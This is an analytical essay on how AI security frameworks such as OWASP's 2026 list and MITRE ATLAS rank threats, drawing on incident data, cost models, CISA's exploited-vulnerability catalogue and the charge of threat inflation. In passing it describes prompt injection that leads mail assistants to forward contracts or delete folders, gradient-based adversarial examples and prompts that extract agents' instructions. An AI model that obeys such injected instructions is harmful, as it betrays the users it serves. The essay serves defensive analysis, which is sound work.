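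An obvious objection is that security is about adversaries. When a model gives a wrong answer that nobody tried to cause, the fault is one of quality, and the remedy is better accuracy testing, probably by a different team with a different budget. On this view, if practitioners took the question to be which risks a security team should defend against, they had good reason to rank misinformation near the bottom, however often it occurs. Patel similarly says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflect what has caused harm. The two rankings can therefore differ without either being wrong.

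There are good replies to this objection. OWASP's list already contains accidents, and few people object to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second, typically begins when users enter confidential data by mistake. Attackers can also exploit model errors they didn't cause. If coding assistants tend to recommend a software package that doesn't exist, a criminal can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to install it. And some defences work against both attacks and accidents. OWASP recommends checking a model's claims before any software acts on them, which would stop some manipulated output and some accidental errors.

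Misinformation therefore reasonably belongs on a list of application risks, which is how OWASP titles its list, but it has a much weaker claim to a place on a list of attacks. This matters when someone cites the 2026 ranking as evidence about attackers, because misinformation is the entry whose rank incident data most clearly raised, and it usually has no attacker. A team that wants to know what criminals are doing should set the misinformation records aside before comparing the rest.

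The high count also calls for caution because false output is easy to notice and report. A customer who receives an absurd answer can post a picture of it, and a judge who looks up an invented precedent will find that it doesn't exist. Neither needs the system's logs. Misinformation may therefore reach a public database more often than a hidden attack that does as much harm.

### What a low count can show

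OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk they are guarding against.

Effects of this kind are real. Few people catch a disease when nearly everyone is vaccinated against it, and it would be foolish to stop vaccinating because cases are rare. But doctors credit the vaccine because they know how common the disease was before and can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people. The low number alone would not be enough. For prompt injection, the accounts of OWASP's method contain a low count and a plausible explanation for it, but no such comparison.

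OWASP's own view of prompt injection makes it harder to accept that defences are good enough to have pushed the most feared risk out of the top ten by count. The project tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. The two claims can be partly reconciled. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that each safeguard lowers the probability that an injection succeeds, but not to zero. Companies may also have limited what a fooled model can do, so that many injections succeed without causing an incident. Yet excessive agency rose to third place because the vote and the incident record both indicated that many companies have not imposed such limits. Companies with poor defences should also still be having incidents, even if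 mature teams are doing well.

At least four other explanations could produce the same low count.

*Few attackers try.* Criminals may have easier ways to get what they want, such as using stolen passwords. If so, the low count accurately reflects present danger, though not necessarily future danger.

*Victims do not notice attacks or do not report them.* An injected instruction may leave no trace except an ordinary-looking request from the company's own assistant. A company that does notice usually has little to gain from publicizing the attack.

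Vulnerability databases were built mainly to help customers identify products they need to patch. If a company runs its own assistant and fixes a flaw in it overnight, customers have nothing to patch, and there may never be a public record of the flaw.

*The classifiers filed the attacks under other headings.* Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle and the final impacts at the centre. One attack can pass through all three rings, so a classifier that allows only one label per record has to choose between them. An investigator would face the same choice with the mail assistant that deletes a folder on a stranger's instructions. Reports tend to describe the damage most clearly, so the record may be labelled by the damage instead of the way in. This would also help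 to explain why injection had so few records while disclosure had many, even though companies work hard to prevent both.

Citadelo goes beyond all of these when it writes that exploitation of prompt injection in live systems is increasingly rare. OWASP compared categories within a single edition, so its comparison cannot show a trend in any of them.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on reporting. Suppose that *n* attacks succeed and that each has the same independent probability *r* of reaching a public database. The probability that none of them does is

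(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 50 attacks occurred and each had a 2% chance of being reported, the probability of an empty record would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. If each had a 20% chance of being reported, the probability would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, and an empty record would be very strong evidence that there had not been 50 attacks.

Finding no reports should change an analyst's estimate much less when few attacks become public. An analyst who considers 50 successful attacks and none equally likely, and then finds no reports, should still give the 50 attacks a probability of about 27% if 2% of attacks become public. If 20% do, the probability is practically zero. At 20% reporting, an empty record makes 14 or more attacks implausible, because the chance of seeing no reports would be below 5%. At 2% reporting, it takes 149 attacks to reach that threshold.

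The formula assumes that each case is discovered independently. If all 50 victims used the same product, one investigation might reveal every case, or nobody might investigate and all 50 would stay hidden. The chance that no case is discovered is then higher than the formula predicts.

The reporting problem also distorts comparisons between categories with recorded incidents, including prompt injection, whose count was low but not zero. Suppose there are 20 public records of prompt injection and 100 of misinformation. If 2% of prompt injection cases and 20% of misinformation cases became public, there were about 1,000 cases of prompt injection and 500 of misinformation, so prompt injection was more common despite having fewer records. A ranking by incident record is reliable only if reporting rates are fairly similar across categories or someone has corrected for the differences.

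This gives OWASP a sound reason not to let the count decide prompt injection's place, but it does not show that good defenses caused the low count. OWASP also applies its evidence unevenly. It treated a high count for misinformation as a warning that practitioners had underrated the risk, and a low count for prompt injection as a sign that practitioners were fighting it well. Both readings may be right, but if a high count would have confirmed prompt injection's first place and a low count does not weigh against it, the incident record did not test that ranking.

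OWASP could defend the ranking without the defense effect. A count of incidents is a poor measure of how much harm each one does. An attacker who controls an agent with access to a company's email and payments can do far more damage than one who makes a chatbot misbehave. Nobody has a complete fix, because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. These are reasons to rank prompt injection high even if attacks are rare. They are explicit judgements about severity and the future, and critics can dispute them as such.

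To find out which explanation of the low count is right, investigators would need information that public databases lack. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Attempts in companies' logs | Successful attacks in confidential investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many | Few, and mostly at poorly defended companies |
| Few attackers try | Few | Few, whatever the defences |
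| Victims miss or conceal attacks | Many | Many, with no public record |
| Databases were built for something else | Could be few or many | Unrelated to the number of public records |
| Classifiers used other headings | Many | Many, with public records in other categories |

Researchers could use logs of blocked attempts to tell whether attackers are scarce or defences are stopping them, provided that companies also reported how many applications they were monitoring. Red teams could measure the defences directly by running the same injections against live systems with the safeguards on and then off. Insurers and breach-response firms could help estimate the reporting rate. If an insurer knew of 40 successful injections and a public database contained two of them, that would suggest a rate of about 5%, though insured victims may not be typical.

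As the easiest check, OWASP could sort its existing 6,639 records again, this time allowing several labels for each and marking whether a real attacker was involved. If prompt injection then rose well up the count, the classifiers' headings would explain much of the low count that OWASP attributes to good defence.

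## The case for ranking threats by observed attacks

The argument for ranking threats by observed attacks rests on four premises:

1. Organisations have limited money and staff for defence.
2. Attackers take the cheapest route to what they want.
3. That route has seldom run through the behaviour of an AI model.
4. Past exploitation is a good guide to future exploitation.

If all four premises are true, a framework should rank attacks by how often people have carried them out, and most AI-specific attacks will rank low. The argument applies more to ranking and spending than to which attacks a framework lists. MITRE can accept all four premises and still keep a technique in ATLAS, labeled as never used by a real attacker.

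### Limited budgets and costly attacks

Defence budgets are limited. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In ordinary software, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a company that fixes every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 may have to deal with over half of all published flaws, although attackers will use only a small fraction of them.

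The best objection is that a company with little to spend should spend it where it prevents the most loss, which depends on what an attack costs as well as how often it happens. A limited budget is therefore not in itself a reason to put frequent attacks first.

Raff and colleagues' cost model shows how much this matters. The break-even rule given earlier, *z* = *p* × *A*, assumes that a successful attack costs the same as any other mistake, but their first equation is more general. Let an ordinary mistake cost 1 and a successful attack cost *k*. As before, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. The expected cost per input is then

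ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *kp*

robust model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *kp*(1 − *A* + *z*)

In each line the first term is the cost of mistakes on normal inputs and the second is the cost of attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets normal inputs wrong. If the two costs are equal, the shared terms cancel and leave

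*kp*(*A* − *z*) = (1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on normal inputs by being less accurate. Solving for *p* gives the share of attacks at which the two models break even:

*p* = *z* / (*k*(*A* − *z*) + *z*)

When *k* = 1, this reduces to the earlier rule. The next table uses the same 95% accuracy as the earlier example, but with an assumed five-point loss from hardening.

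| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary mistake | Break-even share of attacks | Roughly one input in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.55% | 180 |
| 100 | 0.06% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 18,000 |

A record of attacks helps to estimate *p*, but *p* can't settle the ranking alone when the cost of an attack varies this much.

Some of the model's other assumptions are too favourable to hardening. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most a third of the time. If a third of attacks on the ordinary model succeeded, the break-even share at equal costs would rise from 5.3% to about 18%. The equation also leaves out the cost of training, which matters most for companies that make few predictions. An extra $100,000 spent on training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each of 100 million spam decisions,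 but $10 to each of 10,000 loan decisions.

But hardening may reduce accuracy by far less than five points. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of a network intrusion detector, which looks for malicious traffic. Shallow neural networks with fewer inputs resisted adversarial examples better than deeper ones that had undergone robust training. On data that had not been tampered with, one network with a single hidden layer and 30 inputs was 99.94% accurate, against 99.98% for a five-layer network with 123 inputs. If the small network resisted attacks as well as the equation assumes, and a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary error, the small network would be worth using once one input in 2,500 was an attack.

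Supporters of evidence-driven ranking can reply that estimates of an attack's harm need evidence too. Anyone can justify a defence by choosing a large enough *k*. If an attack is assumed to be 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, one attack in 180,000 inputs would be enough to justify the defence.

A company can at least replace guesses about *p* with data. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of the model's predictions, which puts a probable upper limit on the share that are attacks. In the five-point example with equal costs, 56 checks without finding an attack would make a share above break-even implausible, because the chance of finding none would then be below 5%. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, it would take about 5,400 such checks. A bank therefore needs many more checks without an attack than a shop that sorts product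 photographs, and both need experts who can recognise one.

### The cheapest route

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues treat security as a branch of economics. They argue that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attack requires. Real attackers choose the strategy that reaches their objective with the fewest resources, and real defenders prioritise the most likely threats.

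Raff and colleagues give examples of easier ways for attackers to reach their goals. Researchers have shown that someone could alter a medical scan so that a model changes a diagnosis of cancer, but an intruder with that access could more easily edit the patient's record. Malware authors can evade modern antivirus products without machine learning by using off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which disguise a program's code. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which pays better for less effort than deceiving a hospital's models.

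A 2021 contest gives some evidence about how much effort such attacks take. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, the usual measure in research, leaves out the time an attacker spends. The contest shows that experts can beat a detector by hand, but it is harder to say whether this took less effort than an automated attack, since the rules rewarded using few queries, not saving effort.

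Research papers seldom show which attack route takes the least money and effort. Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort. The descriptions of the attacker are also hard to compare, because a "white-box" attacker, meaning one with full knowledge of the model, has the training data in one paper but not in another. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the findings of these papers are still significant.

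A good objection to this premise is that the easiest route depends on the attacker and can change. Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, whose enemies have the resources to try many routes at once, and for banks, where the possible reward keeps attackers trying. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their conventional security.

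AI may already be changing how much work attacks take. The poster for the study by Apruzzese and colleagues includes the comment that the engineering takes more work than calculating an adversarial example, because a criminal needs a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark. AI agents can now do a good deal of engineering. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers' agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. This made it easier to attack through a software flaw, which if anything supports the case for watching conventional routes. But the same kind of agent could presumably build tools for attacking models, and it is unclear which kind of attack is becoming easier faster. A ranking based on last year's attacks would not reflect changes since then.

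### How often attackers have gone through the model

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* refers to a specific way of making adversarial examples. A gradient measures how a model's error changes when someone slightly changes each number that describes the input. In one of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient of the error at *x*)

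Here *x* is the original input and *ε* is a small step. The attacker raises each number in *x* by *ε* if that increases the model's error, and lowers it by *ε* if raising it would reduce the error. To do this exactly, the attacker needs the model's internal parameters. Without them, the attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries, or calculate them on a copy of the model and hope the result also fools the original.

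Some people had already questioned whether such research matched practice. Machine-learning researchers usually call a model robust if it still classifies a certain share of altered test items correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questioned how well that standard applied to deployed systems. At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, some participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, who included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, then looked for evidence.

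Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades but that could still evade a modern detector. This appears to be the phishing study that NIST describes, though the two accounts differ in how they count the doubtful samples.

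A third case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks that make many attempts, including those that query a model repeatedly to learn how it responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer may get no useful feedback and may not even know that a model was involved.

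This is good evidence that attackers often succeed without sophisticated methods, but weaker evidence that they never use them. The phishing sample consisted of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A carefully optimised page could have been classified as harmless with high confidence and never sent to the experts. The incident database's count of zero is also weak evidence when victims rarely notice or report an attack. It is also difficult to tell from a finished input how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues call the task a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to supply. They write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

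An objection from malware research is that an attacker can attack a model without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests which ones the detector handles worst, and repeats from there. This resembles a gradient attack with a less efficient search. The paper assumes such an attacker and doesn't report a real one, but it shows that models wouldn't be safe from automated attack just because attackers didn't use gradients.

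By 2026, the two claims that Apruzzese and colleagues made together have fared differently. The narrow claim, about gradients, has held up fairly well. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) raised the same doubts about attacks on intrusion detectors, especially those whose models keep changing. elShehaby and Matrawy still consider it highly unrealistic that an attacker would have a deployed detector's gradients, because companies run these systems internally and outsiders can't query them. In their own experiments, they give the attacker this access anyway, as a worst case. MITRE's labels are also consistent with the narrow claim, since none of the usual optimisation methods is labelled "realized".

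The broader claim that attackers rarely go through the model is much weaker than it was. MITRE's realized techniques now include prompt injection and model extraction. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. The company presented this as a defence against abuse and now says it will stop. Whether it was malicious is open to argument, but it was a real use of prompt injection outside a laboratory.

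Prompt injection also fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers "use simple tactics to subvert ML-driven systems", since an attacker can hide a sentence in a web page without doing any mathematics. In 2022 simple tactics mostly meant going around the model or making crude changes to an image. With language models, attackers can also just write to the model. Their preference for simple methods was once a reason not to rank AI-specific attacks highly, but it now gives some reason to rank prompt injection above optimised adversarial examples. How high prompt injection should rank overall still depends on how often it succeeds, which the record does not show.

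### Predicting exploitation in ordinary software

Supporters of evidence-driven ranking can point to ordinary software, where people already rank flaws by exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, or KEV. It created the catalogue in 2021 through CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive that required federal agencies to fix the flaws listed. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

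- The flaw has a CVE number, its identifier in the public register of software vulnerabilities.
- Reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it, which CISA defines as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission.
- Affected organisations have a clear remedy, such as installing the vendor's update or, if there is none, removing the product.

KEV counts unsuccessful attempts as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers), but excludes scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code. These exclusions make it much stricter than ATLAS or the 2020 matrix, which both accept demonstrations.

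0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counts 1,814 entries in the catalogue in early December 2026, about one in 175 of the more than 318,000 published CVEs. The catalogue does not include every vulnerability attackers exploit. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts exploitation instead of recording it. It gives each CVE a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, and a percentile that ranks it against other CVEs. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation and scores higher than 95% of others. Empirical Security, which generates the scores, released the fifth version in June 2026. On the company's scale, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1, the new version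 scored 0.633 and the previous one scored 0.514 on the same data.

These figures are strong evidence that data can predict exploitation, but weaker evidence that past attacks alone can. EPSS also uses information about published exploit code, which may come from researchers as well as criminals. Part of the improvement in its fifth version came from a better classifier for finding and sorting that code. KEV excludes demonstrations because they are not attacks, but EPSS can use them as a sign that an attack may follow. A framework modeled on EPSS would therefore give some weight to demonstrations.

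The best objection to the premise is that many of the attacks that matter will be new. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that CISA added 324 flaws to KEV between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Of these, 231 had CVE numbers from 2026, so a defender who looked only at the 2025 catalogue could not have anticipated them. Another 42 had numbers from 2023 or earlier, the oldest from 2008, so years without known exploitation did not guarantee that a flaw was safe.

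Past attacks are more useful for predicting broad patterns. Microsoft had the most entries in both periods, with 38 in 2025 and 41 in 2026, and KBY Technologies notes that products at the edge of a network, such as gateways, appear repeatedly. But these patterns can shift within a year. Cisco's entries rose from 7 to 22, and the number of vendors on the list rose from 92 to 123. For AI frameworks, a record of attacks can probably show which kinds of system attackers favour, provided that the systems stay much the same. That condition is harder to meet for AI agents, which many companies have only recently begun to use.

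CISA itself no longer relies so heavily on whether a flaw is in KEV. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which revised its earlier rules for federal agencies. As Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains, agencies must now consider four factors:

- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in KEV
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit
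- whether success gives partial or total control.

According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether an intruder has already used it. Agencies had 180 days from the directive's release, until 7 December 2026, to meet its timelines.

The directive is closer to a compromise between the two positions than to ranking by observed attacks alone. Only one of its four factors depends on an observed attack. The other three describe what an attacker could do, which analysts can often judge before any attack happens. But agencies no longer have to use the standard severity score, so the directive also moves away from ranking flaws by how bad they look in isolation.

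### AI attacks without a vulnerability number

KEV already covers some attacks on AI systems. In September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models from different companies. In November, CISA added another LiteLLM flaw and gave agencies 14 days to fix it. The flaw in MONAI Label is now listed too. These entries are for versioned products that a vendor can patch.

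AI-specific attacks often have no such product or version. The table applies CISA's conditions to an ordinary software flaw and to two forms of prompt injection.

| Condition | Flaw in LiteLLM | Prompt injection in one named product | Models' general weakness to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Malicious code ran, or an attacker tried to run it | Yes | Only if the injection aims to make the system run code | Varies from attack to attack |
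| Clear remedy | Yes | If the vendor can fix the flaw or customers can remove the product | No complete fix |

An attack through a model's behaviour can still have a CVE number. Raff and colleagues cite one for the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. But a CVE number is not enough for an entry in KEV. Suppose a stranger's email persuades a mail assistant to forward a confidential contract. The attacker has gained something valuable without running malicious code in the ordinary sense, so CISA might not count it as exploitation. Model extraction fits even less well, because a competitor may only have sent a pricing service the same kind of queries that its customers send. Alibaba Cloud's prompts would also be hard to enter, because they did not target a flaw in one particular product and could have affected any agent that read and obeyed them.

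EPSS also depends on CVE numbers and needs far more data than AI catalogues can provide. It scores hundreds of thousands of flaws, and its makers can compare the scores with thousands of exploited flaws each month. ATLAS has only dozens of realized techniques, and some may rest on a single incident. A 30-day probability would also mean little for a whole class of attacks. Somebody will almost certainly attempt prompt injection somewhere in the next month, so its score would stay near 100% whatever an individual company's own risk. A useful forecast would have to be about a particular kind of system, such as mail assistants that can read strangers' messages and send replies.

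MITRE's "realized" label is the nearest existing equivalent to a KEV entry for these attacks. A closer equivalent would need its own identifiers for combinations of technique and system, and a definition of exploitation that covers harmful instructions as well as code. It would also need to accept partial remedies, such as removing an assistant's permission to send email without approval.

CISA's rule of counting failed attempts would be especially useful here, because it could help test whether good defences explain prompt injection's low count. Defenders could set up decoy assistants and record the injections that strangers sent them, including those that failed. The results would depend on where defenders placed the decoys, and would miss attackers who chose their victims individually. But they would give frameworks evidence of what attackers are trying, which neither a practitioner vote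 nor a database of disclosed flaws provides.

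## The charge of threat inflation

Readers who see a long list of threats but few recorded attacks may suspect the list's writers of exaggerating. Political scientists call exaggerating threats "threat inflation", and many of them began studying it after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, separates threat inflation from "ordinary conservatism" by four signs, any of which is enough:

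- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- a run of worst-case claims on matters that have little to do with each other
- double standards that favour evidence for the worst case
- circular reasoning, as when US officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from the weapons.

He finds all four in the US government's case for war and adds that the information needed to refute nearly all of its claims existed beforehand.

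Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They acknowledge that many scholars find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that "attempt" suggests intent, whereas psychologists find that people with something to gain can sincerely believe their own exaggerations. Realist scholars raise another, arguing that leaders who can't know a rival's intentions have to consider the worst case, and that outsiders can seldom tell without hindsight which estimates are implausible.

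*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applies the charge of threat inflation to cybersecurity. A commission at a Washington think tank had warned that America was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace, and noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins reply that a probe is like trying a doorknob, so the number of probes is not evidence of an attack or a breach. They also warn of a "cyber-industrial complex" of companies that sell security to the government and help create the demand for it.

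For AI security frameworks, a workable test has three parts:

1. The claim goes beyond the evidence available when its author made it.
2. The author could have known this.
3. The claim changes what people do, such as what they buy, test or rank highly.

Worst-case planning does not meet the first part, because a team that asks what would happen if someone poisoned its data is not claiming that anyone will. For the same reason, MITRE does not inflate a threat by listing a technique as "feasible". Under the second part, honest error does not count as threat inflation, but proof of bad faith is not required. A failed forecast is not enough to show inflation, because it may have been reasonable when it was made. Nor does a forecast's coming true show that it was well supported at the time.

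### The forecast behind the 2020 matrix

When Microsoft launched the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020, it cited a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory company, as one of the "compelling reasons" to secure machine-learning systems. Microsoft accurately quoted Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), which predicted that "through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples "to attack AI-powered systems".

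The ebook gives no evidence for the figure and does not define "AI cyberattack". The same page describes scammers who use machine learning to write phishing emails, so the term probably covers attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI. If it covered only attacks on AI, the forecast would be modest, since the other 70% of attacks would use different methods, such as stolen passwords.

Some people who repeated the forecast made it much larger. According to Maddox (2019), David Cearley, the Gartner analyst who edited the ebook, told a conference that the figure would be 30% of "all cyberattacks". Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, printed the same version. If there were a million cyberattacks in a year and 1,000 involved AI, the ebook's forecast would mean 300 attacks and the larger version 300,000.

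Others quoted the forecast without its deadline. Dash (2023), in *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?*, left out the opening words "Through 2022" eight months after the forecast had expired. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*, which cites documents from 2024, also omits the deadline and places the forecast directly after survey results. Readers of either would probably have taken the forecast for a current estimate.

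Checking whether the forecast came true would require defining an AI cyberattack and then counting such attacks. The nearest evidence is a survey of 699 people that Gartner (2022) carried out in late 2021, a year before the deadline. It found that 41% of organisations had experienced a known AI privacy breach or security incident. Of these organisations, 60% said that an insider had compromised data, and VentureBeat gives a figure of 27% for malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If that is also a share of the affected organisations, about 11% of all those surveyed had suffered such an attack. But the survey can't confirm or refute the forecast, because it measured the share of organisations affected and the forecast was about a share of attacks. The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database, which found no adversarial examples, can't settle the question either, because victims report so few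 attacks.

The published evidence doesn't support a precise percentage of an undefined quantity. Gartner could have known that, unless its research for paying clients contained better evidence. Microsoft is less to blame because it named its source and kept the wording. Cearley's version is the worst, though he may have misspoken.

Gartner (2026) has since made a forecast that others can check. It expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. That implies the share will grow by about 50% a year. Checking it still depends on what counts as "major", and an incident need not involve an attacker.

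### Demonstrations reported as incidents

Microsoft's own claims at the launch are harder to defend than the forecast it quoted. It wrote that attacks on machine-learning systems were "on the uptick" and gave two examples from 2020, both disclosures of flaws: the first CVE number for a machine-learning component in a commercial system, and the first official vulnerability note on how attackers can make such systems misclassify things. Microsoft also reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but gave no figures. It may have had private evidence, but readers could not judge it.

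MITRE introduced the matrix's case studies by writing that attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". Each of the seven published on launch day began with a "Summary of Incident". Only one, Tay, involved hostile attackers. Researchers or red teams were responsible for the other six, and three of those were exercises by Microsoft or MITRE. In one of the remaining cases, researchers had rebuilt GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, from public information before OpenAI released the full version. In another, about exposed Clearview AI data, MITRE noted that nobody had used adversarial machine learning.

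Cases qualified for the matrix by their target, not their attacker, so most of these had a fair claim to a place. But the phrase "in-the-wild" went beyond the evidence, and Microsoft and MITRE almost certainly knew this, since they had staged three of the attacks themselves. The effect on behaviour is less certain. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* told readers that attackers' methods had already compromised production systems, and gave Microsoft's exercise on its own service as the example, so the wording did mislead somebody. But 25 of the 28 businesses in Microsoft's survey lacked the right tools to secure machine learning, which makes widespread overspending unlikely at the time. Anyone who opened the case studies could also see who had carried out each attack. This looks like mild threat inflation, more in the presentation than in the list.

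The phrase soon became easier to defend, because by early December 2020 MITRE had added four cases, two of which seem to involve real attackers. In one, somebody flooded VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, with altered copies of a ransomware program. Several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware, although most of the files would not run. In the other, attackers used a modified phone to feed fake video to a facial-recognition system and impersonate their victims.

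Dash's article is a much clearer case. It appeared on the website of AIShield, an AI security business belonging to Bosch, which had contributed to the matrix. Under the heading of real-world attacks, Dash lists a sticker on a stop sign, patterned glasses, an altered picture of a panda and handwritten labels that fooled an OpenAI model. He attributes all four to researchers. He also repeats Microsoft's sentence about the increase "during the last four years" without updating it, so a claim about 2016 to 2020 appears to cover 2019 to 2023. The article ends by inviting worried readers to contact the company. It meets the first two parts of the test and was evidently written to meet the third.

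Writers can also inflate an AI threat by relabelling a real attack of another kind. *Combating the Threat of Adversarial Machine Learning to AI Driven Cybersecurity*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a fraud in which criminals sent about 3 million forged emails a day through Proofpoint's servers. The criminals exploited a setting that let them relay forged messages, but the paper presents the fraud as evasion of Proofpoint's machine-learning classifiers. An auditor who relied on this account might test the classifier without fixing the setting.

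OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list is just as loose when it refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". OWASP had classified those records and was in a good position to say how many were disclosed flaws or accidents. The announcement also quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive, who described the list as showing a move "from theoretical attacks to real-world incidents". OWASP also read the counts for prompt injection and misinformation unevenly, which resembles Kaufmann's third sign, the double standard. But openly ranking prompt injection high for its severity is not threat inflation.

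### Companies that sell the defences

Many of the organisations that help write frameworks would profit if people worried more about the attacks in them. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* names 13 organisations behind the 2020 matrix, including the security vendor Deep Instinct, two universities and a university institute. OWASP's newest sponsors include the security companies WitnessAI and Evoke Security. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, is an executive at Exabeam, another security company.

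Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, is involved in both main frameworks. It worked with MITRE on the agent techniques added to ATLAS in September 2025, and it backs the OWASP project. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". He recommended limiting what a fooled agent can reach, which is sensible advice and also the kind of protection his company sells.

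Such an interest is a reason to check a claim, but doesn't show that the claim is false. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply to Brito and Watkins from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, concedes that contractors had flocked to cybersecurity for the money. But it points out that researchers and practitioners had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived.

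Companies close to the products are also often the first to see attacks. Security teams at McAfee and Ant Group supplied the two cases from late 2020 that seem to involve real attackers. Academic researchers mostly supplied demonstrations, and Apruzzese and colleagues needed a security company's data to study real phishing pages. Without vendors, a framework would probably contain fewer real attacks and a larger share of laboratory work.

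This argument supports letting vendors propose entries more than it supports letting them decide the ranking. A company that monitors AI agents constantly sees attacks on them, but it sees much less of the stolen passwords and unpatched servers at businesses that are not its customers. Even a scrupulous vendor may therefore overestimate how common attacks on agents are.

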